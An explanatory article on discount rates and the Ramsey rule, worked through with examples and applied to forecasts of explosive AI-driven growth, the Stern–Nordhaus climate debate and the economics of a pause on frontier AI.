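# Discounting the future when AI is expected to bring explosive growth: the Ramsey rule and the case for an AI pause

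## What is a discount rate, and what does the Ramsey rule say?

Discounting means giving less weight to a cost or benefit the later it arrives. Governments discount when they decide whether a railway or a flood barrier is worth its price, and economists now do the same when they ask whether the world should slow down artificial intelligence. In a pause on frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time), people would give up some consumption to lower the chance of later losses, including human extinction. How worthwhile a pause looks depends on how much later gains and losses count relative to present ones.

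Economists usually set the discount rate with the Ramsey rule, a formula that links it to economic growth. The faster people expect to get richer, the less an extra dollar in the future counts today. At the growth rate rich countries are used to, about 2% a year, the effect is noticeable but familiar. Under some forecasts, AI would raise growth to several times that rate, which is why a formula from the economics of saving now matters in arguments about AI risk.

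### Present value

Suppose a town can spend $90 now on a drain that will prevent $100 of flood damage next year. If the town discounts at 5% a year, the avoided damage has a present value of 100/1.05, or about $95, so the drain is worth building. At 15%, the present value is about $87, and the drain is not worth building. A benefit t years away is divided by 1 + r once for each year, where r is the discount rate, so its present value is the benefit divided by (1 + r)^t. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study of how the British government appraises public spending, sets out this formula.

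In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains the same idea by asking how much consumption society should be willing to give up today, at most, to gain one extra unit at a later date. That maximum is the discount factor, about 0.95 in the town's case at 5%, and the discount rate is how fast that factor falls as the date gets later.

Theorists usually discount continuously, which makes the discount factor e^(-rt). The result is close to that of yearly compounding. At 5%, $100 in twenty years is worth about $37 today with continuous discounting and $38 with yearly compounding. Compounding makes the choice of rate matter much more over long horizons. Greaves calculates that a benefit a hundred years away counts for more than 54 times as much at 2% as at 6%.

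### Wellbeing and consumption

A planner can discount wellbeing, which economists call utility, or consumption. The discount rate on wellbeing is the rate of pure time preference, written ρ. A planner with a positive ρ treats a headache next century as less bad than an identical headache today, purely because it comes later. Consumption means the goods and services people enjoy, plus things such as clean air when they can be sensibly priced. Its rate is the consumption discount rate, r. A planner can set ρ to zero, so that everyone's wellbeing counts the same whenever they live, and still discount consumption steeply, because later people will probably be richer and an extra dollar will do less for them.

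In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey distinguished the discount rate for money from the discount rate for enjoyment. Someone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r must value £1 now and £(1 + r) next year equally, since they can always swap one for the other, so their discount rate for money is r. Their discount rate for enjoyment may differ, because a pound is worth less to them as their spending rises. Ramsey also showed that even at a discount rate of about 0.75% a year, enjoyment today counts for twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later.

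Under the guidance that Freeman and Groom reviewed, British government departments discount money at 3.5% a year but years of healthy life at 1.5%. The health rate leaves out the growth part of the Ramsey rule because, according to the guidance, an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise.

### Deriving the rule

Imagine a planner who wants to make total wellbeing over time as large as possible. At each date t there are N_t people, all with the same consumption c_t, and each gets wellbeing u(c_t) from it. The planner adds everything up, marking down wellbeing at date t by e^(-ρt):

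V = ∫ e^(-ρt) · N_t · u(c_t) dt

Assuming that everyone alive at a given date consumes the same amount keeps the algebra short, but it is a large simplification, and Greaves calls it "far from innocuous". The planner now considers a small trade, taking k units of consumption from people today to give one extra unit to people at date t.

1. The cost today is k · u′(c_0). Here u′ is marginal utility, the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption brings.
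2. The gain at date t, seen from today, is e^(-ρt) · u′(c_t). Population drops out: a unit shared among N people gives each of them 1/N of it, and the N shares add back up.
3. The trade breaks even when cost equals gain, that is when k = e^(-ρt) · u′(c_t)/u′(c_0). This k is the discount factor.
4. To get further the planner needs a particular u. The standard choice is CRRA utility (for "constant relative risk aversion"), u(c) = c^(1-η)/(1-η), or the logarithm of c when η = 1. Its marginal utility is c^(-η), so the discount factor becomes e^(-ρt) · (c_t/c_0)^(-η).
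5. If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then c_t/c_0 = e^(gt), and the factor is e^(-(ρ + ηg)t). Set beside e^(-rt), this gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At η = 1, a person with twice the consumption gets half as much wellbeing from one more dollar, and at η = 2, a quarter as much. The product ηg is the growth term, the part of the discount rate that comes from later people being richer. If people expect to get poorer, the growth term is negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh ρ, a dollar in the future counts for more than a dollar now.

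The formula in step 4 holds for any growth path, because the only thing about the path that matters is how rich people are at date t compared with today. Adding a constant to u doesn't change the rule, because it leaves the slope of u the same, but it matters a good deal when the planner has to compare people being alive with people being dead. Greaves points out that economists hold η constant largely for mathematical convenience. The results depend more on this assumption the further future consumption moves from anything people have experienced.

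### The ordinary case

If ρ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, the rule gives a discount rate of 1% + 2 × 2% = 5% a year. At that rate, $100 received in twenty years is worth about $37 today.

Two factors reduce the value of $100 in twenty years to $37 today: growth and pure time preference. After twenty years of 2% growth, people consume about 1.49 times as much as now. With η = 2, an extra dollar then brings them 1/1.49², or about 45%, of the wellbeing it would bring today. Pure time preference takes off a further 18%, and 0.45 × 0.82 is 0.37. Without growth, the $100 would still be worth $82, so growth accounts for most of the discounting in this ordinary example.

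| Symbol | What it measures | Usual range | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | Mark-down on wellbeing for being later | 0 to 2% a year | 1% |
| η | How fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer | 1 to 2, with some estimates up to 4 | 2 |
| g | Yearly growth of consumption per person | 1 to 2% | 2% |
| r | Mark-down on consumption, ρ + ηg | roughly 1.5 to 6% | 5% |

The best picture of professional opinion on ρ comes from *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), a survey of over 200 experts. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, according to figures quoted from the article in *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a minority favour much higher rates, and the disagreement is largely ethical.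 Published values of ρ may also include more than time preference. The 3.5% discount rate in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* starts from a ρ of 1.5%, made up of 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference and 1 point for catastrophic risk.

Greaves describes a thought experiment from the economist Anthony Atkinson in which money is moved from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000 in a leaky bucket. The more leakage someone would accept before the transfer stops being an improvement, the higher their η. Accepting a 40% loss implies an η of about 0.55, 60% implies 1, and 80% implies about 1.75. Other estimates come from behaviour. Greaves reports a study of insurance purchases that put η between 2 and 4, and work on British income tax that implied 1.97 for 1973–74 but 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s. Freeman and Groom consider 1 to 1.5 the most likely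 range for the UK and recommend 1.25.

Part of the trouble is that η measures three things in the standard model: dislike of risk, of inequality between people alive at the same time, and of inequality between earlier and later people. One number may not fit all three. The dispute over η is tolerable at ordinary growth rates, since raising it from 1 to 2 adds only two percentage points to r when g is 2%. The difference in r grows in proportion to g.

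Growth is the only term in the Ramsey rule that is purely a matter of fact, and it has to be forecast. The Treasury's 2% is the average growth rate of British consumption per person between 1949 and 1999; Freeman and Groom think it is out of date and would use 1.5%. Where the forecast is very uncertain, modellers can give each simulated future its own discount rate. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) does this, so losses in futures with low consumption are discounted less than losses in rich ones.

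### Where the rule came from

Ramsey asked a different question, namely how much of its income a nation should save. He concluded that the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of money should equal the gap between the current rate of enjoyment and the highest obtainable rate, which he called Bliss. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which he conceded was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

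One reason for the severity is that he gave later enjoyment as much weight as earlier enjoyment. Discounting it, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He nevertheless worked out what happens when people do discount it, and the modern rule comes from that part of the paper. Ramsey found that along the best path marginal utility falls at the rate of interest minus the rate of time preference, r − ρ. With CRRA utility and consumption growing at g, marginal utility falls at the rate ηg. Equating these two rates gives r = ρ + ηg, though Ramsey never wrote it in that form.

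Ramsey may have been less firmly opposed to discounting than his famous phrase suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) describe an earlier talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, in which he did discount the future. He may have changed his mind, or made his views more presentable for a journal. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests a third reading, which the notes present as convincing, that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal rate and the paper a rate for public decisions.

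Ramsey also observed that if future inventions make income easier to come by, that is a reason to save less now. He saw a reason to save more as well, since inventions create new wants that people can satisfy better if they have saved. But his formal model allowed only inventions that come with the accumulation of wealth, and it assumed that no misfortune would sweep that wealth away. It therefore covers neither the abrupt jump in output nor the catastrophe that a new technology might bring.

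### Two conditions

Economists are cautious about the Ramsey rule even in ordinary use. Drupp and colleagues found that most of the experts they surveyed did not follow it when recommending a discount rate, although more than three-quarters could accept 2%. Freeman and Groom warn that the rule "is not an accounting identity". Their preferred inputs, including a deduction for rare disasters, give 1.875%, but they settle on 2% after considering bond yields, survey answers and practice in other countries. For AI, two conditions matter more than these adjustments.

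The derivation works only for small changes in consumption, because steps 1 and 2 multiply the change by the slope of the utility function at one point, and that slope is accurate only nearby. Suppose η = 2 and consumption halves. The true loss of wellbeing is twice what the slope at the starting point implies, because each dollar lost hurts more than the one before. If consumption doubles, the true gain is half what the slope implies. With changes that large, the answer depends on which path the planner takes as the starting point. The planner can avoid this by computing V in full for each path. Freeman and Groom recommend this kind of explicit welfare analysis for "transformational" projects, which may alter the economy's growth rate. A worldwide pause on frontier AI would surely qualify.

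The rule still has some use for big decisions, because anyone computing V in full needs values for ρ and η and a forecast of growth. Greaves adds that, on plausible assumptions, analysts can use a small-change analysis to tell whether a plan goes too far or not far enough, even if not by how much. For a pause, such an analysis could help to judge whether one more month of delay is worth the lost output. Freeman and Groom tentatively place catastrophic AI disruption among the dangers to which nobody can attach a probability. They call discounting "toothless" for such dangers, but caution that analysts too often claim that odds are unknowable when they are merely hard to estimate.

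The other condition is that the change must be in consumption, because the growth term depends entirely on richer people getting less from an extra dollar. A life or the survival of humanity is not an amount of consumption, so before applying r to it, the planner has to state how much consumption it will be worth at the date in question. That value may rise as people grow richer.

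## How high does the rate go if AI makes growth explosive?

Forecasts of an AI boom usually take growth of 30% a year as their benchmark. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021), a researcher at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, calls growth in world output at that pace explosive and notes that output would double every two to three years, instead of every 20 to 30 years as it has since 1900. With ρ = 1% and η = 2, the Ramsey rule gives a consumption discount rate of 61% a year at 30% growth.

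The table applies the rule to three growth rates. Growth of 10% a year is roughly what China achieved between 1979 and 2018 while catching up with richer countries. The dollar figures are the value today of preventing a $1 trillion loss twenty years from now.

| Growth of consumption per person | How many times richer people are after 20 years | r with η = 2 | $1 trillion in 20 years, η = 2 | r with η = 1 | $1 trillion in 20 years, η = 1 |
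|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 5% | $368 billion | 3% | $549 billion |
| 10% | 7.4 | 21% | $15 billion | 11% | $111 billion |
| 30% | 403 | 61% | $5 million | 31% | $2 billion |

A government that used the 61% rate would refuse to spend $6 million now to prevent a trillion-dollar loss in twenty years. At that rate, a fixed sum loses half its present value for every fourteen months it is delayed.

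Disagreement over η is tolerable at ordinary growth rates, but here it has a very large effect. In the bottom row, moving from η = 2 to η = 1 raises the present value from $5 million to $2 billion, a factor of 403, the same factor by which people have become richer. The value of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain gives a rate of 38.5% and a present value of about $450 million. Any constant η is a guess for people 403 times richer than today's. Pure time preference hardly matters here, since setting ρ to zero with η at 2 raises the present value only from $5 million to $6 million.

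### Two traps in the 30% figure

Analysts who work in yearly steps use a slightly different formula, 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η. With η = 2, it gives higher rates of 5.1%, 22.2% and 70.7% for the three growth rates. With η = 1, the two formulas give similar rates, and the highest yearly rate is 31.3%.

The trillion dollars is nevertheless worth more under the yearly formula, about $23 million in the 30% case, because "30% growth" means different things in the two formulas. An economy that grows by 30% once a year is 190 times larger after twenty years, while one that grows continuously at 30% is 403 times larger. A 30% rise in annual statistics corresponds to only about 26% in the continuous formula. Two analysts who both assume 30% growth and agree on ρ and η can therefore get present values that differ more than fourfold.

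The other mistake is to use forecasts of total output growth in the Ramsey rule, which needs growth in consumption per person. Population growth accounts for a small part of the difference. Investment could account for much more, because an economy growing at 30% has to put a large share of its output into new machines. Suppose people consume three-quarters of output today but only a quarter in twenty years, with the rest going into data centres and robots. They would then consume 134 times as much as today instead of 403 times, and the trillion dollars would be worth about $45 million today. That is nine times the figure in the table, but still a tiny fraction of a trillion.

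### A boom that starts late, ends or runs away

Since the discount factor depends only on how rich people are at date t, a planner can apply it to a boom of any shape. Suppose growth is 30% during a five-year boom and 2% in all other years. People are six times richer in year twenty whether the boom starts now or in fifteen years, so the planner values a $1 trillion loss in that year at $22 billion in both cases. But the planner values the same loss in year ten at $37 billion if the boom starts now and $607 billion if it starts in fifteen years. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2040s therefore has no reason to apply a high rate to losses in the 2030s.

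When a boom ends, the yearly discount rate falls back, but later losses are still discounted for the growth that took place during the boom. Suppose consumption grows at 10% for twenty years and at 2% after that. From year twenty the planner again discounts each further year at 5%. But people are still far richer than they would have been without the boom, so a $1 trillion loss in year fifty is worth $3.3 billion today, against $82 billion if growth had been 2% all along. The boom reduces the present value of any loss after year twenty by the same factor, about 25. Averaged over the whole period, the discount rate is 11.4% a year for a loss in year fifty and 8.2% for one in year one hundred.

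In some growth models, output becomes infinite at a finite date, a result known as a singularity. This happens when growth feeds on itself strongly enough that the growth rate keeps rising with the size of the economy. A simple version for consumption is c_t = c_0 · T/(T − t), where T is the date of the singularity. With T fifty years away, growth is 2% today, 4% after twenty-five years and 20% after forty-five. The discount factor is then e^(-ρt) · (1 − t/T)^η, which reaches zero in year fifty, so any fixed sum after that date has a present value of zero, however large it is.

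| Growth path (ρ = 1%, η = 2) | $1 trillion in year 20 | $1 trillion in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | $368 billion | $82 billion |
| 2%, with five years at 30% from year 15 | $22 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% for twenty years, then 2% | $15 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Singularity in year 50 | $295 billion | nothing |

A singularity fifty years away reduces the value of a loss in twenty years by only a fifth. The zero should not be taken literally. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) states that infinite output is physically impossible, though growth could accelerate strongly. Davidson has defended models that predict infinite output on the ground that every model applies only within a limited range. He adds that in some models growth rises without limit but output never becomes infinite. If output stays finite, the planner again has a large but finite figure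 for how much richer people have become.

### How likely is explosive growth?

The 30% figure entered the debate through Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present pace. Davidson asked whether economics ruled out such growth before 2100 and concluded that it did not.

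Davidson's main argument rests on a feedback loop. For most of history more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up over the centuries. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% per person ever since. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, extra output could buy extra AI workers, and the loop would close again. Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that explosive growth then follows at more than a third, for an overall chance of more than 10%. Elsewhere in the same work he puts the overall chance at about 30%.

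Growiec and Prettner reach a similar range of growth rates by looking at the growth of hardware. As long as production requires human work, people limit how fast output can grow. Once machines can do every essential task, growth is limited by how fast the economy can add computing power and robots. Computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30% a year, which gives discount rates of 41 to 61% with ρ = 1% and η = 2. They assume that energy and other hardware will not hold computing back, and they describe possible departures from their baseline as highly speculative.

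Most economists do not expect explosive growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the American public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The median forecast for annual US growth in the five years to 2030 was about 2.5% in every group. For the late 2040s, it ranged from 2.5% among economists to 3% among AI experts.

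Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The forecasts for the late 2040s, if it came about, were these:

| Group | Median growth forecast | Median low and high forecasts (10th–90th percentile) | r at the median, with η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 8% |
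| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 9% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 10% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 11.6% |

The last column treats GDP growth as growth in consumption per person, which makes the rates slightly too high. Even the AI experts' median forecast, in the scenario most favourable to growth, gives a rate little more than half the 21% that goes with fast growth. Some individual experts forecast growth well above 10%, but as Karger and colleagues note, no group as a whole came near 30%.

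The economists' most common reason was that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity figures, and they expected the same of AI. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues' literature review includes several recent estimates of AI's effect that are smaller still. The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) implies that AI will add less than 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the long run. The OECD (2025) estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI. If consumption growth rose by the full 1.3 points, r would rise by 2.6 points. The review also includes an estimate of roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

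The low forecasts rest on a serious theoretical objection, which Davidson illustrates with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to put them together, sandwiches appear only as fast as that person works. Something similar happened with farming, which became hugely productive and then shrank to a small share of output, so further gains on farms now barely affect total growth. A few essential tasks that resist automation could hold down growth across the whole economy in the same way. Davidson accepts that this might prevent explosive growth, but he argues that there could still be a long burst before the remaining human tasks come to dominate spending. The boom would then end, and the planner would have to mark down the value of every later date.

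Davidson also reports tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked in American data for early signs of a growth explosion, such as rising productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Five of his seven tests gave evidence against one. The other two suggested the economy was moving toward explosive growth, but so slowly that it would arrive only around 2100. Nordhaus's data stopped in 2014, so they cannot show whether recent AI has changed these trends.

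The survey is better evidence than any single researcher's probability, but it is weaker on extreme outcomes than on ordinary ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire's prominent display of past growth figures may have pulled answers towards those figures. Their rapid scenario also covers a wide range, from AI that narrowly outperforms most people to AI that is far stronger. Beliefs about AI were changing too. The median economist in a separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main survey, though growth forecasts were almost the same in both.

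Karger and colleagues split the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16% of the spread, and disagreement about how fast AI would advance for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Two people could therefore agree that machines will outperform humans at most tasks by 2030, yet forecast such different growth that they use discount rates of 5% and 61%.

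### Discounting when nobody knows the growth rate

With growth forecasts this far apart, a planner has to average the discount factors they imply, instead of averaging the forecasts and putting the result into the Ramsey rule. The economists Martin Weitzman and Christian Gollier showed why. An example is a $1 trillion loss thirty years from now, with even odds that consumption grows at 2% or at 30% for the whole period.

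1. Each growth rate has its own discount factor. At 2% growth, r is 5% and the factor is e^(-0.05 × 30), or 0.223. At 30% growth, r is 61% and the factor is about 0.00000001.
2. The planner weights each factor by its probability and adds them up. Half of 0.223 plus half of almost nothing is 0.112, so the loss is worth $112 billion today.
3. The effective rate is the constant rate that would give the same factor over thirty years. It is 7.3%.

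Average growth in this example is 16%, at which the Ramsey rule would give a rate of 33%. The trillion dollars would then be worth only $50 million, but the correct value is more than two thousand times higher.

Step 2 is right because the expected gain in wellbeing from one more unit later is an average over the possible futures, and the gain in each depends on how rich people are. In the fast-growth future, people are so rich that the unit adds almost nothing to their wellbeing, so nearly all the expected gain comes from the slow-growth future, where they are poor enough to value it. A bigger boom can therefore reduce the expected gain by at most the small amount that the fast-growth future contributes.

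The table repeats the calculation for different chances of 30% growth over the same thirty years, with 2% growth otherwise.

| Chance of 30% growth | Rate from average growth | Effective rate | $1 trillion in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | $223 billion |
| 14% | 12.8% | 5.5% | $192 billion |
| 30% | 21.8% | 6.2% | $156 billion |
| 50% | 33% | 7.3% | $112 billion |
| 90% | 55.4% | 12.7% | $22 billion |

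The 14% row uses the economists' probability of rapid AI progress and assumes that such progress would immediately bring 30% growth, far more than those economists expect. The 30% row makes the same assumption about growth but uses Davidson's probability of explosive growth by 2100. Even on these deliberately generous assumptions, the effective rate is only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points higher than with no boom. A planner who is 90% sure of explosive growth should still use a rate of 12.7% rather than 61%.

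The effective rate also falls as the loss gets further away. With even odds, the planner halves the loss's value only once, however long the wait, so the halving adds less to the annual rate over a longer period. The rate is 8.5% for a loss in twenty years, 7.3% for thirty and 5.7% for a hundred. Weitzman concluded more generally that the distant future should be discounted at close to the lowest possible rate.

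Gollier raised a puzzle about this reasoning. Suppose the planner invests a dollar today at a return that is either 5% or 61%, with even odds. On average, the dollar grows to about $44 million in thirty years. By that measure, a trillion dollars in thirty years is worth only about $23,000 now, and the highest rate dominates instead of the lowest. But the huge payoff arrives only in the future where everyone is already extremely rich. Gollier and Weitzman later showed that the two methods agree once the planner weights each payoff by what a dollar is worth to people when it arrives.

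Growth could also turn out to be slow. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible if AI does not transform research, because new ideas are getting harder to find and population growth is slowing. Suppose there is a 20% chance of no growth for thirty years, a 60% chance of 2% growth and a 20% chance of 30% growth. The effective discount rate is then 4.2%, lower than if growth were certain to be 2%, because an extra dollar matters most if people are no richer than they are now. Using the average growth rate of 7.2% would wrongly give a discount rate of 15.4%.

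All of this assumes that the loss would be the same size however fast the economy grows. That is reasonable for a flood or a leaking store of nuclear waste, but much less so for damage caused by AI, because the AI systems most able to do harm may exist only in the futures where AI has also made people rich. If the $1 trillion loss can happen only in the 30% growth case, the slow-growth case contributes nothing, and with even odds the planner values the loss at less than $6,000 instead of $112 billion. Before discounting a loss that a pause on AI might prevent, an analyst therefore has to ask in which futures it would occur and whether it is a fixed sum.

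## What did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about, and what carries over?

Economists argued over ρ and η in the 2000s while debating how much to spend on slowing climate change, which would do most of its damage decades or centuries later. The British government had asked Nicholas Stern to study the problem. His main critic was William Nordhaus of Yale, who had built one of the first models of the economy and climate together. Both used r = ρ + ηg, but Stern's carbon price was roughly nine times Nordhaus's.

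The *Stern Review* (2006) called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions. It estimated that unchecked climate change would be as bad as losing at least 5% of world output every year, and that governments could avoid the worst of it for about 1%. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus concluded that the case for such drastic early action depended on combining a near-zero ρ with a particular utility function.

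### Two sets of numbers

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 2 |
| Consumption growth, g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Consumption discount rate, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| $1 trillion loss in 100 years, valued today | $247 billion | $4 billion |
| Price per ton of carbon dioxide | about $85 | about $10 |

Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. Their different rates of pure time preference account for 1.4 points, Stern's lower growth forecast for 0.7, and their different values of η for the remaining 2.

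Stern and Nordhaus both used discount rates that changed over time, because their growth rates did. Drupp and colleagues put Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%, which is what his parameters give if growth slows to 1.5%. Stern warned that a low ρ does not by itself make r low. He gave the example of ρ at zero, η at 1.5 and growth of 2.5%, which makes the discount rate 3.75%.

The carbon prices in the last row of the table reflect disagreement about the damage as well as about discounting. Nordhaus isolated the effect of discounting by putting Stern's ρ and η into his own model and changing nothing else. His recommended price for 2015 rose about tenfold, from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon, or from $10 to $98 per ton of carbon dioxide.

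### Why Stern set ρ close to zero

Stern started from the premise that a generation that will exist has the same claim on our attention as the present one. He found no ethical reason to give people's suffering less weight because they are born later. He placed himself in a tradition of economists that began with Ramsey and included Roy Harrod, who called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

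The remaining 0.1% is an allowance for human extinction. If there is a small, constant chance each year that something like a meteorite wipes everyone out, the probability that people are still around at date t is e^(-ρt). Their wellbeing should count in proportion to that probability. Stern's team worked out what different values of ρ would mean on this reading:

| ρ | Chance of extinction within 10 years | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
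|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 78% |

Stern thought that even a 9.5% chance of extinction per century looked high. Nordhaus did not defend his rate of 1.5% a year purely as an allowance for extinction. Anyone who did would have to believe that humanity will probably not last the century.

The allowance covers only dangers that the policy under study cannot change. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years, or about 0.5% a year, and adds that 0.5% to ρ. The more dangerous AI was, the less the future would count and the less worthwhile a pause would look. The analyst should add to ρ only the danger that would remain with or without a pause, and model the rest as something the pause reduces.

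Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticised Stern for leaving out a rival ethical view, which they trace to David Hume. On this view, people may properly care more about those close to them than about strangers. Someone who accepts it can discount the wellbeing of distant generations, just as they might discount that of distant foreigners. Beckerman and Hepburn also thought the view probably matches public attitudes around the world.

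This objection is stronger against climate policy than against caution over AI. A person may care little about people born in 2150, but most of those who would die if AI went badly wrong in the 2040s are alive now, including many people's own children. Partiality towards one's own generation is therefore a weak reason to discount their deaths, though it is still a reason to give less weight to the generations who would never be born.

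### Why Nordhaus started from the market

Stern takes the prescriptive approach to discounting, in which the planner chooses ρ and η on ethical grounds and accepts whatever discount rate follows. Nordhaus takes the descriptive approach, in which the planner starts from the returns people earn and accept on their savings and picks ρ and η so that the Ramsey rule reproduces them. His parameters give 5.5%, close to his estimate of the real return on capital.

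Nordhaus's case rests on opportunity cost, or what the same money could do elsewhere. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now to prevent $10 billion of damage in a hundred years. At Stern's 1.4%, the avoided damage is worth $2.5 billion today, so the project passes easily. But if ordinary investments earn 5.5%, the government could invest the $1 billion instead and leave future people about $245 billion, enough to repair the damage twenty-four times over. On this reasoning, a low discount rate leads a society to choose poor investments for the people it means to help.

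Nordhaus also objected to a planner imposing an ethical view that people's own saving decisions do not support. He described the Stern Review's planner as "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

Stern had several answers:

- Markets work badly over long periods, and people are often short-sighted, so interest rates are poor evidence of what people would want on reflection.
- There are many market rates, and the descriptive approach does not settle which one to use. A safe government bond and a share in a company earn very different returns.
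- When people save, they weigh their own later years against their present ones, partly in the knowledge that they may die first. Their choices do not show how they would weigh their grandchildren's lives against their own.

The opportunity-cost argument also assumes that someone invests the money and gives the proceeds to the people who suffer the damage. If the government spends the $1 billion on tax cuts that people consume, nobody in a hundred years is better off. Stern (2014), *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, added that much of the discounting debate had paid too little attention to how large the damage might be. Large enough damage would lower growth itself, making today's market returns the wrong guide for discounting.

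Stern conceded that when a project affects only people now living, their own choices between sooner and later are strongly relevant to how it should be discounted. Most climate damage will fall on people not yet born, but much of the possible harm from AI over the next ten or twenty years would fall on people alive today. A defender of Stern's ethics could therefore use market evidence to weigh an AI-related loss of income in 2040 but refuse to use it for the loss of later generations.

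### Different parameters, same interest rate

Nordhaus made his strongest point by accepting Stern's near-zero ρ. The Ramsey rule has two free parameters, so a planner can match a given interest rate by lowering one and raising the other. At Stern's growth rate of 1.3%, matching a real return of 4% requires an η of 3 if ρ is near zero, or a ρ of 2.7% if η is 1.

Nordhaus ran his model with ρ at 0.1% and η at 3, which he chose to keep interest rates realistic. The recommended carbon price came out almost the same as in his standard run, so near-zero time preference did not by itself lead to drastic early cuts. Stern's result came from combining a low ρ with a low η.

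A planner who adopts an η of 3 for the interest rate it produces should, to be consistent, also support enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones today. If one person is ten times as rich as another, an η of 3 makes a dollar worth 1,000 times as much to the poorer one, so the planner would take $900 from the rich person to deliver $1 to the poor one. Few governments behave as if they believed that. With an η of 1, the dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person.

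Nordhaus illustrated the other extreme with an imaginary flaw in the climate that would take 0.1% of world consumption every year, starting in two centuries and continuing forever. Because this loss grows with the economy, growth cancels out when η is 1, and Stern's planner discounts the loss by only 0.1% a year. With a constant population, removing the flaw is worth 0.001 × e^(-0.2)/0.001, or 0.82 of a year's world consumption, which is about ten months. With Nordhaus's own parameters and 2% growth, the discount net of growth is 3.5% a year, and removing the flaw is worth about fourteen minutes of consumption.

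Ten months is a startling amount to give up for a small problem, but the figure is so large because it adds up the loss over thousands of years. Most analysts of AI have in mind money losses within a few decades, which do not lead to such an extreme result.

### How much should people save?

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta criticized Stern's η rather than his ρ. He agreed that future wellbeing should count fully, but argued that an η of 1 gives too little weight to the gap between richer and poorer people. At η = 1, a 1% loss to someone living on $1,000 a year is as bad as a 1% loss to someone living on $100,000. A planner using this value would take $10 from the poorer person to give slightly more than $1,000 to the richer one. Since later generations will probably be richer, the planner would ask people today to make large sacrifices for them.

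Dasgupta calculated the saving rate that Stern's parameters imply in a simple economy with no new technology and output proportional to the stock of capital.

1. If each dollar of capital earns r a year and people save a share s of their income, capital and consumption both grow at s × r.
2. The Ramsey rule says that the best growth rate is g = (r − ρ)/η.
3. Setting the two equal gives s = (r − ρ)/(ηr).

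With a return of 4% and Stern's parameters, the optimal savings rate s is 97.5%, so people would have to live on a fortieth of their income for the benefit of richer descendants. Nordhaus's parameters give a rate of 31%.

Kenneth Arrow had earlier raised a similar problem. In the same kind of economy with ρ at zero, the best saving rate is 1/η, or 67% to 100% for η between 1 and 1.5. Arrow proposed raising ρ to 1% to lower it. Stern's team replied that this was an arbitrary fix, and that more realistic models would lower the saving rate without a higher ρ.

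Both parts of the reply hold up. Raising ρ to 1% in Dasgupta's example lowers the saving rate only to 75%, while raising η to 2 instead halves it. A more realistic model also lowers the rate. In the standard growth model, each extra machine adds less output because there are only so many workers to run them. If capital earns a third of all income and wears out at 5% a year, Stern's parameters and 1.3% growth imply saving about 33% of output. That is high for a rich country, though China has saved more.

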